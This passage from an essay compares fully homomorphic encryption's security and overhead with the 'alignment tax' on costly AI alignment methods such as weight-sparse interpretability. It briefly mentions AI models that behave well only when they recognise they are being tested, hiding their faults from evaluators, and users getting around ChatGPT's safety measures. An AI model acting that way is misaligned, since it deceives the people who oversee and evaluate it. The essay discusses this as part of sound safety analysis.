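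With logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) equals 2 to the power (log n)², and the third column of the table gives this exponent. The algorithm actually needs far more computation, because the formula omits the constants and the effect of the rank. The last column multiplies every exponent by the same factor, chosen to make the amount of computation at n = 256 equal 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which CIRG says is still much too low.

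| Degree n | Typical use | Exponent of n^(log n) | Exponent scaled to 1,000 at n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | ML-KEM, ML-DSA | 64 | 1,000 |
| 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | TFHE, one gate | 100 | 1,563 |
| 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | CKKS | 225 | 3,516 |
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | CKKS with bootstrapping | 256 | 4,000 |
| 2¹⁷ = 131,072 | Rarely used | 289 | 4,516 |

Doubling n from 32,768 to 65,536 raises the new attack's exponent by only 14 percent, while it roughly doubles the exponent for older attacks with the same modulus and noise. If somebody made the new attack practical, larger polynomials would be a poor defence against it. Goldwasser advises choosing parameter sizes that can withstand AI-driven improvements in attacks, but an FHE user doubling n to follow this advice would double the size of every ciphertext and key for a small gain against this attack.

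The table doesn't suggest that FHE is about to be broken. On the scaled figures, an attacker would have to shrink the exponent by a factor of 31 at n = 65,536, or by a factor of 8 at n = 256, to bring the attack's complexity down to 2¹²⁸.

But the scaling may make FHE look more secure than it is. CIRG's estimate is for standards with more than one component, and the single component of most FHE schemes may reduce the computation the attack needs. FHE can also use a much larger modulus. A CKKS modulus can have 1,700 bits, compared with 12 for ML-KEM and 23 for ML-DSA. Ryan lists the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank among the factors that strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. A much larger modulus with errors of similar size helps the older attacks, and it could help this one too.

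TFHE is exposed despite its smaller polynomials. It stores data in plain LWE ciphertexts, but its public bootstrapping key contains the secret key for that data, encrypted with ring-LWE. Anyone who broke the ring-LWE encryption would get the secret key and could read all the data.

Using several components looks like the least burdensome precaution, since the attack becomes much harder as the rank rises. The definitions of BGV and TFHE already allow it. With four components, the key for multiplication would be about six times as large and each ciphertext would hold a quarter as many values. These are serious drawbacks, but far smaller than those of giving up the structure altogether. Whether four would be enough depends on the open question Aaronson raised about the rank.

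CIRG generally recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, but this is harder to do for FHE. Key exchange can do it with little overhead by running two methods and mixing the resulting keys, so that an attacker has to break both. An FHE server would have to run one scheme's operations inside the other, which multiplies their overheads, so two 10,000-fold slowdowns would become a 100-million-fold slowdown. If all the candidates for standards rest on lattices, FHE also has no second foundation to choose.

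FHE users have reason to care before quantum computers exist, because an attacker can copy ciphertexts now and decrypt them later. A genome or medical record may still be valuable by then, though a password or a caller's number will probably be worthless. Anyone can copy the encrypted balances in Zama's protocol, because they are public.

### A classical attack on paper

A second result from autumn 2026 needs no quantum computer. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which Smart produced by prompting ChatGPT, turns the method behind the refutation into an attack on ring-LWE. The main version of the attack assumes that the secret contains only 0s and 1s, as in the original TFHE, and that the errors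 fall within a narrow known range.

For one ring-LWE sample, the attack's running time is 2 to the power of a constant times nr/√log(nr), where r depends on the range of the errors. If the errors can take eight values, r is 5. With n = 65,536 and the constant taken as 1, the exponent is about 76,600, so the attack would be slower than trying every possible secret, which takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ attempts.

Even that comparison is generous. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is itself an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

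### Attacks that use decrypted results

FHE users have faced a more practical weakness since 2021, when Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that an attacker who sees CKKS ciphertexts and some of the decrypted answers can recover the secret key. The usual definition of security doesn't cover this attack because it assumes the attacker sees only ciphertexts.

The attack needs little more than a division. In the modulus-switching example, the ciphertext was a = 4,321 and b = 3,263, the modulus was 10,001, and the secret was s = 3, so b − 3a was 301 modulo 10,001. An exact scheme would reveal only the message bit, but a CKKS user publishes 301, which includes the noise. The attacker subtracts 301 from b to get 2,962, divides by 4,321 modulo 10,001, and obtains 3. Real secrets are long polynomials, but the same division works for them, and Li and Micciancio recovered keys from the main CKKS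 libraries of the time.

The owner can fix this by adding fresh random noise before sharing a result. If she publishes 317 instead of 301, the same division gives 1,806. But the added noise has to be much larger than the error it hides. If it is 30 bits larger, the program either loses 30 bits of precision in its answers or carries 30 more bits through every multiplication. Over 11 successive multiplications, the second option lengthens the modulus by about 330 bits and slows down every operation.

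In 2024 two groups, one led by Marina Checri and the other by Jung Hee Cheon, showed that exact schemes, which cryptographers had at first thought immune, are vulnerable if decryption sometimes fails. An attacker who sees a wrong answer learns that the noise has just crossed its limit, and can recover the key from enough such answers. Cheon's group broke the default BFV settings of the OpenFHE library and simulated an attack on TFHE-rs.

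Libraries had allowed occasional failures because this makes programs faster. They also estimated noise by assuming that errors are independent and partly cancel. Adding 1,000 independent ciphertexts typically raises the noise about 32-fold. But an attacker who can choose the computation can add 1,000 copies of the same ciphertext, which raises the noise 1,000-fold.

Preventing these attacks requires larger parameters or a firm limit on which computations the server may run. A patient attacker could exploit even a failure rate of one in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. This is the main reason Zama sets a much stricter limit of one in 2¹²⁸.

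The danger depends on who sees the results. In Apple's photo search, the phone decrypts the scores and keeps them, so the server gets little information it could use in an attack, provided the phone doesn't reveal when a decryption has failed. Companies that compute joint statistics usually want to share the answer, sometimes with the party that did the computation. They need the protection, and benchmarks that leave it out understate the computing resources they need for FHE.

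## What the case implies for alignment methods with a large cost

Most companies choose cheaper, weaker protection over FHE, even though FHE has a security proof. The same could happen in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some alignment methods would give strong evidence that a model is safe, but a developer with competitors might never use them because they would make the model far more expensive to train or run.

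### The alignment tax

Researchers call the extra cost of an aligned system the alignment tax. According to Wiktionary, the term first appears in an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and he called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

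LessWrong's *alignment tax* includes developers' time, extra computation and lost performance in the tax, as well as money. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. In the worst case, the system loses all its performance when it is aligned. EA Forum's *alignment tax* describes two responses that Christiano distinguished. One is to persuade developers to accept the tax or help them coordinate to do so. The other is to reduce the tax by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align.

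Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separated lost performance, development cost and delay in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He converts lost performance into a running cost. If the aligned model needs T percent more computation per answer to do as well as the unaligned one, the tax is T percent. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent, which is a twofold overhead. (Leike also gives the example of a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks and puts its tax at 40 percent. Only three of the four answers are extra, so by his own definition it is 30 percent.)

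Developers pay a development cost once, however many people use the model. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. He thought most of that sum would be the same for a model ten times larger. Running costs grow with every query, and they make up almost all of FHE's overhead. Delay is a separate problem, because money can't always shorten it. OpenAI's alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse code and data.

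### The argument by analogy

The history of FHE suggests an argument about alignment methods with a large tax:

1. A proof that a method works puts no useful limit on its cost.
2. The cost can fall a millionfold and still be too high for most uses.
3. People compare a method with the cheapest substitute they can tolerate, not with having no protection at all.
4. A proven but costly alignment method may therefore go unused when it matters.

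FHE shows that all of this can happen, but alignment could differ at any step.

### A proof says little about cost

Gentry's theorem allowed the work per gate to be any polynomial in the security parameter, and program obfuscation is an even clearer example of how little such a bound guarantees. While FHE hides the data from whoever runs the program, obfuscation lets anyone run a program on ordinary inputs and get ordinary outputs without learning how it works. A company could hand out a program containing a secret key, and users could use the key only in the ways the program allows.

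*Obfuscation* (2026), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes how cryptographers learned to obfuscate programs. In 2001 they proved that the ideal form, which reveals nothing beyond the program's outputs, is impossible. They then worked for about twenty years on a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs compute the same function, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers can now construct this weaker form under reasonable assumptions.

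The construction nests several layers of encryption, one of them ordinary FHE, and each layer evaluates the one inside it. Buterin puts the running time above λ¹⁰. For λ = 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,200 years at a billion steps per second. The real figure is far higher because the formula leaves out constants and further factors. Buterin writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that running one of these protocols would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

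A newer design called diamond iO is much faster, though still infeasible. Its speed depends on assumptions that cryptographers have tested much less. FHE became faster in a similar way when its designers accepted the extra structure of ring-LWE. An alignment method might also become more efficient by giving up part of what made it trustworthy, so a gain in efficiency would not always be an improvement.

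Alignment has no general theorem like Gentry's. The closest proposals would prove something about one AI system at a time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. For an AI that designs drugs, the specification could limit how harmful its molecules may be.

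Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such systems could stay competitive with AI that has no guarantees. But they expect "immense computational complexity" in building and checking one of their safest options, a world model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. They suggest combining simpler approximate models, much as scientists treat water as a fluid without tracking its atoms.

Even a finished proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million and a million steps, that probability is 37 percent.

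Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would make proofs much easier to produce. AI has become far better at formal mathematics since 2024, which reduces the work needed for the verifier but doesn't show whether the world model is right about people. Dalrymple and colleagues consider people too complex for a model that is both accurate and easy to understand, so they propose allowing for a range of possible human behaviour instead.

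### How far the cost would have to fall

FHE was at first about a trillion times slower than computing on unencrypted data, so even after a millionfold improvement it was still about a million times slower. The alignment methods whose overhead has been measured start with much less of it.

The best-documented alignment method with a large cost comes from interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. If researchers fully understood a model's computations, they could look for deception directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. Ordinary networks are difficult to understand because each neuron connects to many others and responds to unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most connections have a weight of exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about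 one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing accuracy. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and a later step copies the type to the end of the string.

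This understanding let them predict mistakes. The circuit that measures how deeply a list is nested takes an average over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a network whose weights are mostly zeros needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and use than an ordinary model of comparable capability. This is because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and only about 60 trillion on everything else. When the non-zero weights are scattered, the chip either multiplies a lot of zeros or uses its slower circuits. Training also involves calculations that stay dense even when the weights are sparse.

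Like FHE's overhead, the overhead of sparse networks has a part that engineers can reduce and a part they probably can't. Gao and colleagues think training methods and software could improve considerably. But even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to deliver each weight to the right place, so they consider it impossible for these models to match the hardware efficiency of ordinary ones. They don't estimate how large the remaining gap would be, but they conclude that training frontier models this way will be infeasible.

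Follow-up work has confirmed the benefit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain each non-zero weight in a way that still held on new text. It succeeded for about 15 percent of the weights in one sparse model and 10 percent in another, compared with about 1 percent in an ordinary model. That still leaves at least 85 percent unexplained. The method also still needs substantially more computation than ordinary training, according to a November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and it is hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even 100 million would be one-eightieth of the parameters in the small language model that Bel-0 runs.

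A thousandfold improvement would have made little difference to most FHE users in 2010, but it would remove the overhead of weight-sparse models. However, the hardware limit seems to rule out an improvement that large, and a tenfold improvement would still leave an overhead of 10 to 100 times.

### The cheapest tolerable substitute

Apple and Google had FHE expertise but still ran their large AI models in sealed hardware instead. AI developers also have cheap substitutes for costly alignment methods, and the most popular ones may have a negative alignment tax, meaning they make models more useful overall.

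When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model's scores fell on some tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in reversed most of the drop. On average, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt. A 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, quoted by Wiktionary, found that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes". Developers had commercial reasons to adopt this kind of training.

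Testing comes with no guarantee, though. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers can miss serious failures. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. A model might also behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested.

That possibility makes the substitute riskier than it was in the FHE case. Researchers can attack sealed hardware and publish what they find, so its customers have some idea of the risks they are accepting. But if a model hides its faults during testing, its developer may believe that cheap methods are good enough and see no reason to pay for better ones.

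Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch. The 10 percent figure is his judgement. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He notes that the products also differed in other ways.

Interpretability methods with lower overhead are also appearing. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights alone and allowed only eight neurons per layer to be active at a time. They tested how well a language model could predict a neuron's activity from a short description of it. The sparse model scored 87 percent, and an ordinary model with the same prediction loss scored 61 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. To match the ordinary model's performance,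 the layers containing these neurons had to be eight times as wide. However, the model has only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how to simplify the attention step of a trained model without making its predictions worse.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, provides the strongest evidence against a large alignment tax. It describes Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its results through a layer of human-readable concepts just before it produces each word. Users can see which concepts contributed to an answer and turn them up or down. The concept layer makes up 4 percent of the model's parameters, and that share would shrink in a larger model. In training runs covering a thousandfold range of computation,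 the performance penalty was small and did not grow with scale.

Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. This difference in training makes it hard to say how much of the gap the method causes. The method also explains less than weight-sparse training is meant to. It shows which concepts affect the output, but most of the model's computation happens before the concept layer, in an ordinary opaque network.

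| Method | Stated cost | What it provides | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Small circuits that people can follow | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Sparse activation (Korznikov and colleagues) | Some layers eight times as wide | Neurons with a clear meaning | Five layers |
| Concept layer (Madsen and colleagues) | 4% of parameters | Concepts behind each answer | 8 billion parameters |
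| Human feedback (InstructGPT) | 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost | Better behaviour, no guarantee | Commercial products |

In the table, much as in the market for private computing, the options with the strongest guarantees also have the largest overheads. But the table has only four rows, and Steerling-8B suggests that interpretability can be useful without a large overhead.

### From overhead to delay

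For an AI developer, a large overhead mostly means falling behind. Suppose that a model's capability depends only on how much computation goes into it, and that the developer's supply grows g-fold each year. A method with a k-fold overhead then puts the developer behind an equally rich competitor by

log k / log g years.

If the supply of compute grows fourfold a year, it takes 2.8 years to offset a 50-fold overhead and 6.0 years to offset a 4,000-fold one. These overheads are the two lowest slowdowns in Google's FHE demonstrations. The growth rate is an assumption, so the table also shows other rates.

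| Overhead | Growth of 2× a year | 4× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (a 10% tax) | 50 days | 25 days | 15 days |
| 50 | 5.6 years | 2.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 4,000 | 12.0 years | 6.0 years | 3.6 years |

Exponential growth makes large overheads less damaging than they sound. Raising the overhead from 50 to 4,000 is an 80-fold increase, but with supply growing fourfold a year, it adds only 3.2 years to the developer's lag. But the competitor's supply keeps growing too, so the developer stays 2.8 years behind for as long as the overhead remains at 50. If the overhead halves every year, the lag shrinks by six months a year.

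Anthropic, a leading developer, recently accepted a much shorter delay. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At fourfold annual growth, a six-week delay is equivalent to an overhead of about 17 percent. A 50-fold overhead would mean a delay about 24 times as long, and the 100-fold to 1,000-fold overhead of weight-sparse training would mean one 29 to 43 times as long.

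This doesn't show the longest delay Anthropic would accept. The company chose to delay without an incident forcing it to, and waiting longer would not have given it a proven alignment method. A developer that had found clear signs of danger in its own model might wait much longer than six weeks. Still, the delay a safety-minded company has chosen is far shorter than the one that the methods with the most overhead would require.

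### Paying the tax on part of the work

Microsoft and Apple made homomorphic encryption practical by using it for a tiny share of their computation, and some alignment methods allow the same approach. Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to understand narrow but important behaviour in a frontier model, such as deception, rather than everything the model does. They trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with converters between the two at every layer, so that changing one understandable node in the sparse model changes the matching behaviour in the ordinary one. In a small test, they switched the node for quotation-mark type, and the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

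Partial use works only if someone chooses the right part. Apple knows which data is private before the computation starts. But a developer examining a model for deception has to know what kind of text will bring it out, and may leave out the dangerous case.

Leike suggests another limited use, in AI systems that do alignment research. These systems don't have to compete for customers, so he thinks a 10-fold or even 100-fold performance tax could be acceptable. Suppose the research would normally cost 1 percent as much as developing the next AI system. An 11-fold overhead (a 1,000 percent tax) would raise this to 11 percent. A 50-fold overhead would raise it to half the development cost, which a worried developer might pay, but a 4,000-fold overhead would raise it to 40 times that cost, which no developer could pay. Leike adds that delay would still matter, because the research has to keep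 up with the systems it is meant to make safe.

### Where alignment differs from encryption

A company that pays for FHE protects its own users, who may choose its product for that reason. A developer that pays for alignment also protects people who never use its models and can't reward it. The market should therefore support even less spending on alignment to protect these outsiders than on FHE. Market pressure works better for everyday faults, because a customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files will complain or leave. This probably helps explain why developers adopted training on human feedback so quickly.

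Harm to outsiders is also a common reason for governments to step in. Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to meet strict safety standards, and they want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to carry the same burden of proof. Leike writes that competing companies can't take on significant alignment taxes unless somebody enforces alignment standards on all of them. If every developer has to meet the same standards, none of them loses customers by doing so.

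However, a legal requirement doesn't reduce the method's overhead. At fourfold annual growth, a law that imposed a 1,000-fold overhead would set developers back by five years, so in the short term it would work much like a ban on new frontier models. Legislators may accept that if they think the danger is great enough, but they would find it much easier to require a method with an overhead of 10 percent. A higher overhead would also give a larger advantage to any country that didn't adopt the rule.

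AI may also reduce the alignment tax faster than cryptographers reduced the overhead of FHE. AI models produced both of the surprising lattice results of autumn 2026, and similar models could look for more efficient ways to align their successors. Gao and colleagues expect automated tools to help interpret circuits that are too large for people to work through. But AI also speeds up ordinary AI development. As with faster chips and FHE, the tax falls only if AI helps alignment methods more than it helps the models they compete with.

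Finally, FHE is a single case, and is well known partly because it has stayed slow for so long. Buterin compares obfuscation today with SNARKs in 2010. SNARKs are short proofs that a computation was done correctly, and have since become familiar tools for blockchain developers. He hopes that researchers and AI systems will remove obfuscation's bottlenecks one at a time until a run takes a day on a powerful graphics processor, which he thinks would be fast enough for many uses. SNARKs could just as easily have been used to argue that proven methods become practical. A fair estimate of the odds would need a list of techniques that were possible at first but required a great deal of computation, including those that improved so quickly that few people remember the problem.
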